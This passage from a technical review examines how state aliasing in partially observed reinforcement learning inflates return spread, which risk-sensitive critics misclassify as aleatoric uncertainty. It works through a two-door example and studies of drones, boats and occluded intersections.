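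Implicit quantile networks, which Will Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, use the same loss but take the level $\tau$ as an extra input, so one network can estimate the return at any level. At the junction, the network learns a step function that is −4 for levels below 0.55 and +10 above. Averaging its output over levels between 0 and $\alpha$ gives the CVaR, which is −4 at $\alpha=0.2$.

These critics all learn the right distribution for the junction, but they would learn the same one in the twin task, where the doors really are random.

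### Critics that predict a variance

A simpler critic outputs only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ and treats the return as normally distributed. Its usual loss is

$$\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

which is smallest on average when $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ match the mean and variance of the data, here 2.3 and 48.51.

The critic predicts the correct variance but the wrong distribution shape. Its prediction is a bell curve centred on 2.3, a return that never occurs, and the curve's CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is −7.45, well below the worst payment in the task. For a door that the agent knows to be good, the same calculation gives 2.7, close to the true value of 3. This kind of critic handles aliasing poorly because aliasing mixes states with different likely returns, and such mixtures often have several peaks, which a bell curve can't represent.

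In *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Antonov and Dayan (2024) saw a similar misfit without any hidden state. They compared four learning algorithms on a task with two loops, one of which ended in a reward drawn from a distribution with two peaks. The algorithm that assumed normally distributed returns approximated the return distribution least accurately.

### Ensembles and Bayesian value estimates

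A predicted return distribution doesn't show how much data it is based on. To estimate that, researchers train an ensemble of networks or keep a Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible value and changes as data arrive. They use the disagreement among the networks, or the width of the posterior, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose each member of an ensemble estimates the mean return from its own $n$ openings of the left door. The variance between the members' estimates is 48.51/$n$, which is about 0.49 after 100 openings and 0.005 after 10,000. Each member's estimate of the variance of returns, however, converges to 48.51. Anyone who treats disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty and the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty will therefore classify the whole effect of aliasing as aleatoric.

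Bayesian methods give the same result. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) use a posterior over the environment's transition probabilities. For each environment drawn from this posterior, they calculate the policy's expected return. This calculation averages over chance outcomes, so the resulting distribution of values reflects only uncertainty about the transition probabilities. As data accumulate, the distribution narrows to a single value, which is 2.3 if the model treats the junction as a state.

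Real ensembles follow this pattern only roughly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses two extremes. When the training objective determines the prediction, disagreement between the ensemble's members falls to zero even if real uncertainty remains. When networks can fit a fixed dataset exactly in many ways, their disagreement reflects their random initial weights, and its scale depends on a training setting.

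Confusing disagreement with predicted spread can lead to bad decisions. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it uses the return distribution in place of uncertainty about the mean. The paper adds that the reverse substitution can be just as damaging for a risk-sensitive agent.

Antonov and Dayan measured one consequence using the value of perfect information, which is how much more reward an agent expects if it learns an action's true mean return and can then change its choice. Agents that calculated this value from the return distribution kept overestimating it, because the spread in returns never went away. The Bayesian agents' estimates dropped to nearly zero. The overestimate did little harm in this task. The ordinary categorical agent took the best path in 93% of trials, compared with 84% for its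 Bayesian counterpart.

At an aliased junction, a value of zero is also misleading. After unlimited experience, the agent knows that each door has a mean return of 2.3 and the exit gives 2, so it has no more to learn about the means. Knowing which door is good would still raise its average return from 2.3 to 8.6, but an agent that explores only where its estimates disagree has no reason to look for that information.

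### Separating the two kinds in one critic

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both kinds of uncertainty from a quantile critic. They treat the network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain given the data. If $y_i(\theta)$ is the estimate of the $i$-th quantile, they define

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big).$$

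Epistemic uncertainty is the variance in a quantile's estimate across plausible networks, averaged over quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across quantiles after averaging the networks' estimates of each one. The two add up to the total variance. Sampling many networks would take a lot of computation, so Clements and colleagues use two. They estimate epistemic uncertainty as half the mean squared difference between the two networks' quantiles, and aleatoric uncertainty as the covariance of the two sets of quantiles.

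With 20 quantiles, training at the junction might go as follows.

| Quantiles at −4, network A | Quantiles at −4, network B | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 29.4 | 23.52 |
| 12 | 10 | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 48.51 |

As the networks' predictions converge, the epistemic estimate falls to zero and the aleatoric estimate rises to the full variance, including the 39.69 that a reliable cue would remove.

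Clements and colleagues assume a Markov decision process, and their critic takes fully observed states as input. Their proofs of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty use only the networks' outputs, so they hold equally well for an aliased observation, and the results don't show that the input has changed. But interpreting the aleatoric part as "intrinsic stochasticity in the environment" is then no longer valid.

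One-step learning makes the error worse. Clements and colleagues train their networks on the next estimate instead of the whole return, so the estimates at the cue also include the spread at the junction. Both networks make the same mistake, so their predictions match and the epistemic estimate at the cue is zero, even though the prediction is wrong.

In their experiment on risk, which had no hidden states, an agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff, where wind blew it off the ledge with probability 5%. The route along the ledge had a mean return of 4.8, and the safe route always gave 4. Agents that subtracted a multiple of the aleatoric estimate from each action's value learned to take the safe route. The agent could see its position and the wind was random, so the estimate was correctly labeled aleatoric. If the wind had followed a hidden schedule with the same average frequency,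 an agent that saw only its position could have produced the same estimate.

Papers in this literature commonly assume that the agent observes the state. Antonov and Dayan make this assumption, as do Luis and colleagues, and *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which adapts four uncertainty methods from supervised learning, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to "irreducible environment stochasticity". *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the doctoral thesis of Carlos Luis Goncalves, first author of the work on value distributions, covers both value distributions and partial observability, but in separate chapters.

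### What the label "aleatoric" means

The label is correct for the junction in the sense that neither more episodes nor a larger network will narrow the prediction, because no function of the junction alone can distinguish the two doors. But as a description of the world, the label is wrong for 82% of the variance. A researcher who reads it that way may conclude that the agent must accept the risk or avoid the door, when the agent only needs to remember the cue.

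Bellemare and colleagues wrote that the return distribution describes the "intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment". This wording is more careful than that of many later writers because it allows for randomness that exists only from the agent's point of view.

Engineers had already argued about whether to classify uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric, and in 2009 Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded that the choice is up to the modeller. As Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) summarise it in *Position*, modellers use the two labels to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The uncertainty caused by a missing variable is epistemic if someone plans to measure that variable. Once they stop looking for further variables, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, though some of it may become epistemic if someone later identifies another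 variable to measure.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that adding hidden variables to a model can reveal structure in what looked like noise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the model has the right variables. The junction fits this category well, because a critic without the cue has the wrong variables and neither of its two uncertainty estimates measures this.

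Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data can remove, but measure it as mutual information, the average amount by which learning some unknown quantity would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Young constructs a case where the definition and the measure conflict. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are random and unrelated to the bit, and the task is to predict a label in another region, where every label equals the bit. The mutual information between the bit and that label is one bit, so all the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure. Yet no amount of data from the training region reduces it, although a single label from the other region would remove it.

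Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires a different kind of observation. The two-door task fits this scheme if the hidden bit is the position of the good door in the current episode, because earlier episodes contain no information about it but the cue reveals it. The payment from the left door has an entropy of 0.99 bits, of which 0.76 is mutual information with the good door's position, so by this calculation most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The ensemble classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric because its members differ in their weights, not in their assumptions about where the good door is.

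### Logged data and delphic uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's decisions instead of collecting its own experience. Hidden states can then make a risky action look safe.

Suppose the log comes from an agent that saw a reliable cue and always opened the matching door, but the log records only the junction, the chosen door and the payment. Each door paid +10 in 90% of its logged openings. A critic trained on this log predicts a mean return of 8.6 for either door, but a memoryless agent that acts on the prediction and always opens left will average 2.3. The position of the good door is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

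The log also fits a world with no hidden state, in which both doors always pay +10 with probability 0.9. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, define a third kind of uncertainty for such cases. They consider every world that would have produced the same log, and call the variation in a policy's expected return across these worlds "delphic" uncertainty. With $w$ for the world and $\theta$ for the critic's parameters, the variance of the estimated return $Q$ has three parts:

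$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w,\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]\mid w)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}.$$

The policy of always opening left has an expected return of 8.6 in one of the example's two worlds and 2.3 in the other. If the worlds are equally likely, the policy's delphic uncertainty is 3.15², or 9.92. A longer log would not reduce it, because both worlds would produce exactly the same log.

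Pace and colleagues estimate delphic uncertainty by training several models with different assumptions about the hidden variable and measuring the variance among their value estimates. They then subtract a multiple of this variance from the agent's learned values. They first tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment in which the log omitted whether patients had diabetes. The delphic estimate did not shrink with more data. It rose as the logged decisions depended more strongly on diabetes, and it was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

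Another experiment removed known variables, such as age and diagnosis, from records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. With 14 variables hidden, the proposed method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for the standard method it builds on. With none hidden, the scores were 67.6 and 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. These scores are estimates from the records, since nobody treated patients according to the learned policies.

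Delphic uncertainty does not cover ordinary aliasing. If the agent that produced the log could not see the cue either, its choices would be unrelated to the good door's position. The log would fit both the two-door task and the twin, but every memoryless policy has the same expected return in both, so the delphic part would be zero. The spread caused by aliasing would again be counted as aleatoric. Pace and colleagues also note that policies with access to history are equally prone to confounding when they learn from logged data.

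### Agents that can ask or look again

The dispute over dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic has sharpened since 2025, mainly because of chatbots and other agents built on language models. These agents can ask a question when a request is ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about the request is aleatoric given the conversation so far, because it is irreducible, but also epistemic, because the agent could reduce it with its next question.

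A change of label is unsurprising when new information changes the kind of input a model receives. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this explanation for a table of data, where a new column creates a new kind of input. But a chatbot's input was always a string of text, and an answer only makes the string longer. The same distinction applies at the junction. Giving a memoryless agent the cue changes the kind of input it receives, whereas an agent whose input is its whole history can walk back and read the sign without being redesigned, because doing so only lengthens its history.

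Kirchhof and colleagues also cite measurements by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Kirchhof and colleagues propose studying what a request leaves unspecified, which questions would help, and how an agent should explain its remaining uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses their argument to distinguish cases where an agent should proceed with caution from cases where it should ask for clarification.

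By September 2026, usage of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" had drifted far enough for the terms to switch meanings. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that samples several interpretations of what the user wants and predicts its next action under each. The agent treats disagreement between these predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and asks the user. It treats uncertainty that remains under a single interpretation as epistemic and checks the world, including the state of its environment. A hidden door would be a source of epistemic uncertainty in this scheme, but of aleatoric uncertainty under the method of Clements and colleagues.

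Defenders of the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty blame its alleged failures on the mathematics built around it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) quotes Sale and colleagues (2026), who call these failures "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Alamri and colleagues argue that measures of uncertainty follow from the choice of a model and a loss function, so there is no need to argue over definitions in advance. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves want to keep the terms for the training phase, where the practical question is which data to collect next.

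This defence holds for the junction once the description includes the inputs. Clements and colleagues' estimator correctly implies that another million visits would not improve a memoryless agent's prediction. Young objects that calling uncertainty "reducible" then requires specifying the kind of data, which everyday use of the word leaves out. Calling it "aleatoric" likewise requires specifying the inputs.

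## How aliasing changes risk-averse behaviour

The spread that aliasing adds can change which action a risk-averse agent takes. The agent may refuse an option that it could recognise as good from its history, or accept one that it could recognise as dangerous.

### Refusing a good door

Suppose the agent at the two-door junction takes whichever option has the highest CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$. If it has no memory, the worst quarter of either door's returns are all −4, so it takes the exit, which gives 2. A risk-neutral memoryless agent opens a door, because each door's mean return is 2.3.

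An agent that remembers a reliable cue can evaluate the good door separately. That door loses only 10% of the time, so the worst quarter of its returns includes some wins, and its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.10\times(-4)+0.15\times 10}{0.25}=4.4.$$

The agent therefore opens the good door, which raises its average return from 2 to 8.6. It also does better by its own risk-averse standard, because it opens a good door after either cue. The CVaR of its return, measured before the episode starts, rises from 2 to 4.4.

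At $\alpha=0.1$ the agent takes the exit even if it remembers the cue. The worst tenth of the good door's returns are all losses, so its CVaR is −4. The agent is avoiding a real risk, which memory can't remove.

More generally, if a door loses with probability $p$ and $\alpha$ is at least $p$, its CVaR is $10-14p/\alpha$, which is higher than the exit's 2 when $\alpha>1.75p$. An agent without memory, for which $p=0.55$, opens a door only if $\alpha$ is above 0.9625, which is almost risk-neutral. For an agent that remembers a reliable cue, the threshold is 0.175. For any $\alpha$ between these two thresholds, remembering the cue changes the choice. The table gives the CVaR of the door that matches the cue, or of either door for an agent without memory, and the resulting choice.

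| $\alpha$ | No memory | Cue right 80% of the time | Cue always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4, exit | −4, exit | −4, exit |
| 0.25 | −4, exit | −4, exit | 4.4, open |
| 0.5 | −4, exit | 2.16, open | 7.2, open |
| 1 | 2.3, open | 6.08, open | 8.6, open |

At $\alpha=0.25$, no memoryless policy has a higher CVaR than always taking the exit, so the memoryless agent hasn't miscalculated. The agent would also take the exit in the twin task, so someone who only watches it leave can't tell which task it is in.

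### Accepting a rare hazard

Aliasing can also make an agent too bold. Suppose that an observation usually comes from a harmless state, in which going ahead pays 1, but that 2% of visits come from a hazard state, in which going ahead costs 100. Turning back always costs 10. For a memoryless agent, the CVaR of going ahead at $\alpha=0.25$ is

$$\frac{0.02\times(-100)+0.23\times 1}{0.25}=-7.08.$$

This is better than −10, so the agent goes ahead on every visit, even when a warning sign it has just passed shows that it is in the hazard state, where going ahead always loses 100. The hazard makes up only 8% of the worst quarter of returns, and harmless visits make up the rest.

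The example fits the earlier result that mixing lowers CVaR. The two states' separate CVaRs average −1.02, so the pooled CVaR of −7.08 is too pessimistic on average, but it is far too optimistic in the state where the choice matters most.

Making the agent more cautious replaces this error with another. Below $\alpha=0.184$, the pooled CVaR of going ahead is worse than the −10 return from turning back, so the agent turns back on every visit, although 98% of visits are harmless. An agent with a reliable memory would turn back only in the hazard state and average a return of 0.78, compared with −1.02 for always going ahead and −10 for always turning back. No choice of $\alpha$ gives the memoryless agent this policy, because it has to follow the same rule in both states.

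The agent's choice also depends on how often it met the hazard in training. At $\alpha=0.25$, it would turn back every time if it had met the hazard on more than 2.7% of visits. An agent trained where the hazard occurred on 2% of visits would keep going ahead after moving to a place where it occurred on 10%, unless it continued to learn.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the current state from uncertainty about what will happen next. Its method applies CVaR to the immediate cost across the states the agent considers possible. If the agent assigns the hazard state a probability of 2%, this calculation also gives −7.08, so a different risk measure does not solve the problem by itself. The agent needs evidence that raises the probability above 2.7%, and here that evidence is in its history.

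### A drone that adjusts its own caution

Small drones are a natural place to look for these errors because they sense little of their surroundings. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reviews drones that weigh less than 50 grams. These drones can usually carry less than 15 grams of equipment, which rules out the laser scanners that larger robots use for mapping. The drones' electronics run on about 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

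Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained a 27.5-gram quadcopter to fly to a goal through unfamiliar obstacles. Its four sensors measured distances of up to 4 metres forwards, backwards, left and right. The agent received these four distances, the drone's position and its distance from the goal. The sensors could not detect an obstacle between two beams, so the agent could receive the same input whether the path was clear or had an obstacle just outside a beam.

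The critic was an implicit quantile network with three ordinary hidden layers and no memory. It was trained in simulation, first with up to five obstacles and then with six to twelve. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −25 for a collision, with smaller penalties for flying close to obstacles and for taking time. In each training episode, it chose actions by CVaR at a random level between 0 and 1.

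After training, a rule adjusted $\alpha$ during flight. Liu and colleagues wanted the drone to be careful where the outcome was uncertain and fast elsewhere. Their measure of uncertainty is the variance of the lower half of the predicted returns, taken around the median. If $q_i$ is the predicted return at level $i/N$, this lower-tail variance is

$$v=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\big(q_i-q_{N/2}\big)^2.$$

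At each step, the rule works as follows:

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest CVaR at the current $\alpha$.
2. It computes $v$ for that action and subtracts the previous step's value, which gives the change $f$.
3. It lowers one weight, $w_1$, by $\eta f$ and raises another, $w_2$, by the same amount. The step size $\eta$ was 0.5.
4. It sets the next level to

$$\alpha=0.1+0.9\,\frac{e^{w_1}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}}.$$

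With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.55. If the lower-tail variance rises by 2, $w_1$ falls by 1, $w_2$ rises by 1, and $\alpha$ drops to about 0.21. If the variance then falls by 2, $\alpha$ returns to 0.55. Successive changes always cancel, so $\alpha$ depends only on how the present variance compares with the variance at the start of the flight. The rule gives the agent no memory of the obstacles it has passed, although Liu and colleagues describe it as forecasting.

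They correctly attribute the spread in returns to "stochasticity of the environment or partial observability", but the rule responds to both sources in the same way. In the rare-hazard example, 4% of the lower half of returns lie 101 below the median, so the lower-tail variance is about 408. Such a rise in variance would push $\alpha$ almost to 0.1, and the agent would turn back on every visit.

At the two-door junction, an agent using this rule would be more cautious about a door it knows to be good than about one it can't identify. When it can't identify the doors, more than half of the returns from either one are −4, so the median is −4 and the lower-tail variance is zero. For a door it knows to be good, the median is +10 and one fifth of the lower half of returns are −4, so the lower-tail variance is 0.2 × 14² = 39.2.

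In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested each agent on 100 random layouts with two, six or twelve obstacles. With two obstacles the agents performed about equally well. The results with twelve were:

| Rule for $\alpha$ | Success rate | Collision rate | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 8.05 s |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 9.46 s |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 13.23 s |
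| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 18.52 s |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.15 | 11.76 s |

The most cautious fixed setting cut collisions by more than half but barely improved the success rate, because 24% of its flights ran out of time. The adaptive rule had about as few collisions and was much faster. It succeeded on only three or four more flights in a hundred than the fixed levels of 0.25 and 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

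Results were similar in real flights. Each of three agents made 15 flights across three rooms with artificial trees, boards and cylinders. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and a laptop ran the policy. The risk-neutral agent collided five times. The adaptive agent and the agent with $\alpha=0.1$ never collided, but the adaptive agent was about two to four seconds faster on average than the $\alpha=0.1$ agent in each room.

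Most of the spread in the simulated returns probably came from aliasing. The simulator executed every movement exactly and added only slight noise to the sensors, so someone who knew the full layout could have predicted nearly all the results of a given sequence of actions. It is less clear how much of this spread memory could have removed. An agent could remember an obstacle that had crossed a beam earlier, but memory would not reveal one it had not yet detected. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent with memory.

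Another test suggests that memory might have helped. When the drone flew into a U-shaped obstacle, every agent got stuck in the corner. Liu and colleagues attribute this to such shapes being rare in training. To get out, a drone must fly away from the goal and then not turn straight back, which is difficult for an agent that can't remember having been in the corner.

### A boat among hidden currents

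In a second navigation task, from *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023), a small simulated boat crosses a 50-metre square containing obstacles and vortices. It can detect obstacles up to 10 metres ahead, but it doesn't observe the currents. It measures its velocity over the seabed, which is the sum of its own steering velocity and the current, and a single measurement can't separate them. An agent that remembered its past accelerations and turns could largely work out the steering velocity and subtract it. Memory should therefore be able to remove some of the aliasing in this task.

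Lin and colleagues trained a memoryless implicit quantile network to maximise the mean return, and lowered $\alpha$ only after training. With four vortices and six obstacles, the boat reached the goal in 94% of tests at $\alpha=1$ and 87% at $\alpha=0.25$. With eight vortices and ten obstacles, these rates fell to 76% and 60%. Lin and colleagues describe the agent at $\alpha=0.25$ as "so conservative that it tries moving far enough to avoid any risks".

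In the harder tests, the boat left the map in 3% of runs at $\alpha=1$ and 29% at $\alpha=0.25$. Its other failures, collisions and timeouts, fell from 21% to 11%, so the cautious agent was avoiding some of the dangers it had learned about. Training episodes ended only when the boat hit an obstacle, reached the goal or used up 1,000 steps, so the agent had no reason to learn that leaving the map would count as a failure.

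Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) returned to this task in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* and described aliasing explicitly. They write that "similar observations may correspond to markedly different latent dynamics", which makes it hard to judge from the current observation how cautious to be. Their proposed method, PAIQN, varies the agent's attitude to risk during training and uses a new rule for choosing actions afterwards.

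CVaR uses only the lowest quantiles of the predicted returns, whereas PAIQN gives every quantile a weight. During training, the agent draws these weights at random, so it sometimes judges actions mainly by their bad outcomes and sometimes mainly by their good ones. The variation shrinks as training continues, until the agent chooses by the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error from this variation vanishes, but their proof assumes that the input is a Markov state, and the boat's observations are not Markov states.

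When the trained agent acts, it considers every set of weights $w_k$ close to uniform and scores each action by the worst of the resulting averages:

$$Q_\rho=\min_{w}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kz_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\ln(Kw_k)\le\rho.$$

Here $z_k$ is the predicted return at the $k$-th of $K=64$ levels, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The radius $\rho$ limits how far the weights can move from uniform. The minimum puts extra weight on low returns but still gives some to high ones.

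Zhang and colleagues tested each method on three sets of 50 layouts and counted leaving the map as a collision. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal on easy layouts, with four vortices and six obstacles, and on hard layouts, with eight vortices and ten obstacles.

| Rule for choosing actions | Standard training, easy | Standard training, hard | PAIQN training, easy | PAIQN training, hard |
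|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | 30.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 54.7 | 43.3 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| Risk-neutral, $\alpha=1$ | 92.7 | 73.3 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| Lower-tail variance | 89.3 | 65.3 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Robust weighting | not reported | not reported | 97.3 | 86.7 |

With standard training, the agent did worse the more cautious it was, and at $\alpha=0.25$ it failed in most runs. The lower-tail variance rule that had worked for the drone also did worse than maximising the mean. On the hard layouts, the new training raised the risk-neutral success rate from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the robust weighting added another four percentage points.

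The robust rule succeeded with very little caution. For a small radius, it scores an action at about its mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. With $\rho=0.005$, the value used for the boat, the penalty is one tenth of a standard deviation. For normally distributed returns, CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ lies about 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Even a small penalty can change the agent's choice when two options are close in value, as in the two-door task. Without memory, a door's robust score is about 1.6, so the agent would take the exit. A door it knows to be good scores about 8.2.

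Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor drone task. With standard training, the lower-tail variance rule succeeded in 68.7% of flights, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed level, $\alpha=0.5$. Collision rates were similar, at 6.0% and 6.2%. PAIQN succeeded in 84.0% of flights when it maximised the mean and in 84.3% with robust weighting. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training, and the adaptive rule showed no clear advantage over a well-chosen fixed level.

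### Other reasons for excessive caution

The boat's failures at $\alpha=0.25$ look like what aliasing would cause, since the agent couldn't see the currents and avoided routes it could have completed. But Zhang and colleagues do not report an agent with memory, so their results don't show how much of the agent's excessive caution came from its lack of memory, and at least two other problems could have caused that caution.

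Changing $\alpha$ after training is one way to make an agent avoid a risk that it would never have taken. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) give a fully observed example in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. The agent's first action either ends the task with a return of 0 or leads to a second choice, between a gamble and a certain return of 1. A risk-averse agent should continue and take the 1. But if the critic learned its estimates from a risk-neutral policy, which gambles at the second choice, its estimate for continuing includes the spread of the gamble's returns. A risk-averse agent using these estimates therefore ends the task with a return of 0.

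The same error could affect the boat even without hidden currents. If the risk-neutral agent passed close to obstacles in training, a cautious agent that intends to keep its distance would still evaluate each route using returns from the bolder policy. Lowering $\alpha$ after training does not always do harm, however. Hoel and colleagues note that Bernhard and colleagues reduced collisions at a simulated intersection this way in 2019.

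The critic may also estimate the lower tail badly, and the two boat studies offer some evidence that it does. At $\alpha=1$, their success rates were close, at 94% and 92.7% on easy layouts and 76% and 73.3% on hard ones. At $\alpha=0.25$, they were 87% and 30.7% on easy layouts and 60% and 17.3% on hard ones. Both studies used the same kind of critic, risk-neutral training and the same numbers of vortices and obstacles. Zhang and colleagues adapted the simulator, so there may be other differences, but the results matched much better when the agent acted on average returns than when it acted on the lower tail. Aliasing alone doesn't explain why two similar critics would give such different estimates of the worst quarter of returns.

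A wheeled robot with memory became more cautious without failing in this way. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained the robot under two kinds of restricted sensing. In the narrow setting, it could detect obstacles only within an arc of a little under 90 degrees in front. In the sparse setting, it sensed along 18 narrow beams spread around it. All the agents used a recurrent network to summarise past observations.

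In the narrow setting, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 reduced collisions from 1.15 to 0.67 per episode and the average reward from 459 to 404. In the sparse setting, collisions fell from 0.55 to 0.19 and reward from 505 to 488. Choi and colleagues also gave $\alpha$ to the policy and the critic as an input, so the estimates could change with $\alpha$. This removed the mismatch between training and use that affected the boat. Because the robot had both memory and matched training, we cannot tell from these results which of them kept it from becoming far too cautious.

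### Occluded intersections

Driving experiments show that a memoryless agent can also be cautious without failing. Hoel and colleagues simulated a 12-metre truck approaching an intersection where buildings hid some of the crossing traffic. The agent received only the current positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles it could see. They trained a separate agent for each value of $\alpha$, unlike in the boat studies.

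In light traffic, the risk-neutral agent drove through at full speed whenever it saw no other vehicle. It crossed in 15.8 seconds on average and collided in 10.8% of tests. The agent trained at $\alpha=0.5$ slowed down near the hidden area so that it could stop if a car appeared. It crossed in 24.0 seconds on average and collided in 0.1% of tests.

In heavier traffic, with the buildings further from the road, lower levels continued to reduce collisions at the cost of time:

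| $\alpha$ used in training | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

Much of this caution was probably justified. If a car has been behind a building since the truck came within range, remembering earlier observations does not reveal it, but slowing down gives the agent time to see more before committing itself. Memory could help if the car was visible a few seconds ago and then disappeared behind the building. Hoel and colleagues did not separate these cases.

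Other drivers' intentions were also hidden. In one test, the second of two approaching cars had slowed down because the first was turning. The agent took the second car's low speed as a sign that it would turn too, and predicted that driving on would usually be safe, with a small chance of a collision. The second car went straight on. Hoel and colleagues show that limiting the variance of the predicted returns would have prevented the collision by making the truck stop. A record of what the first car had done might have given the agent a better explanation for the second car's speed.

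*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) tested agents with a short memory. A simulated car had to cross or merge at occluded intersections, and its learned policies received the five most recent observations. When another driver slowed down to give way, the distributional agent predicted better returns from accelerating than it did in a similar scene where the driver kept going. A single observation of position and speed may not reveal whether the driver intends to give way until it is too late to be useful.

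A separate safety layer overrode any action that might be unsafe under worst-case assumptions, so no agent collided. Kamran and colleagues instead compared the agents on crossing time and a measure of how harshly the safety layer intervened. The results below are for accurate sensors and traffic in which 30% of drivers gave way.

| Policy | Average crossing time | Safety interference |
|---|---|---|
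| Distributional, $\alpha$ chosen for speed | 9.80 s | 25.0 |
| Distributional, $\alpha$ chosen for comfort | 11.73 s | 10.0 |
| Mean returns only | 20.00 s | 10.8 |
| Fixed rules | 7.69 s | 83.6 |

The agent that estimated only mean returns took about twice as long as the distributional agents, but a risk measure did not cause this, since the agent gave no extra weight to bad outcomes. Kamran and colleagues attribute its slowness partly to penalties for worst-case events, which can make an agent that learns only averages drive very conservatively. They did not train an agent on a single observation, so the benefit of adding the four earlier observations is unknown.

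## Tests that separate aliasing from outcome noise

The navigation and driving studies don't show how much of their agents' caution came from aliasing. Sorting returns by observation isn't enough to measure this, because the two-door task and its twin have the same return distribution at the junction. A researcher also needs either the hidden state, which a simulator can often supply, or a record of what happened before and after each observation.

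### Variance explained by the hidden state

If the simulator exposes its state, the test is a direct application of the variance split. The researcher runs a fixed memoryless policy, records the observation, action, hidden state and return at each step, and groups the records by observation and action. Within each group, the share of the variance that the state explains is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,a]\,\big|\,o,a\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G\mid o,a)}.$$

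For opening left at the junction, the share is 39.69/48.51, or 82%. In the twin it is zero.

Small samples inflate this share. If there are many states and only $n$ returns from each, the states' average returns differ by chance, which produces a share of about $1/n$ even when the state has no effect. In a simulator with continuous positions, the agent may never visit the same state twice, in which case $n=1$ and the state appears to explain all the variance in returns. The standard correction estimates the variance within states, divides it by $n$, and subtracts the result from the variance between the averages. It needs at least two returns from each state.

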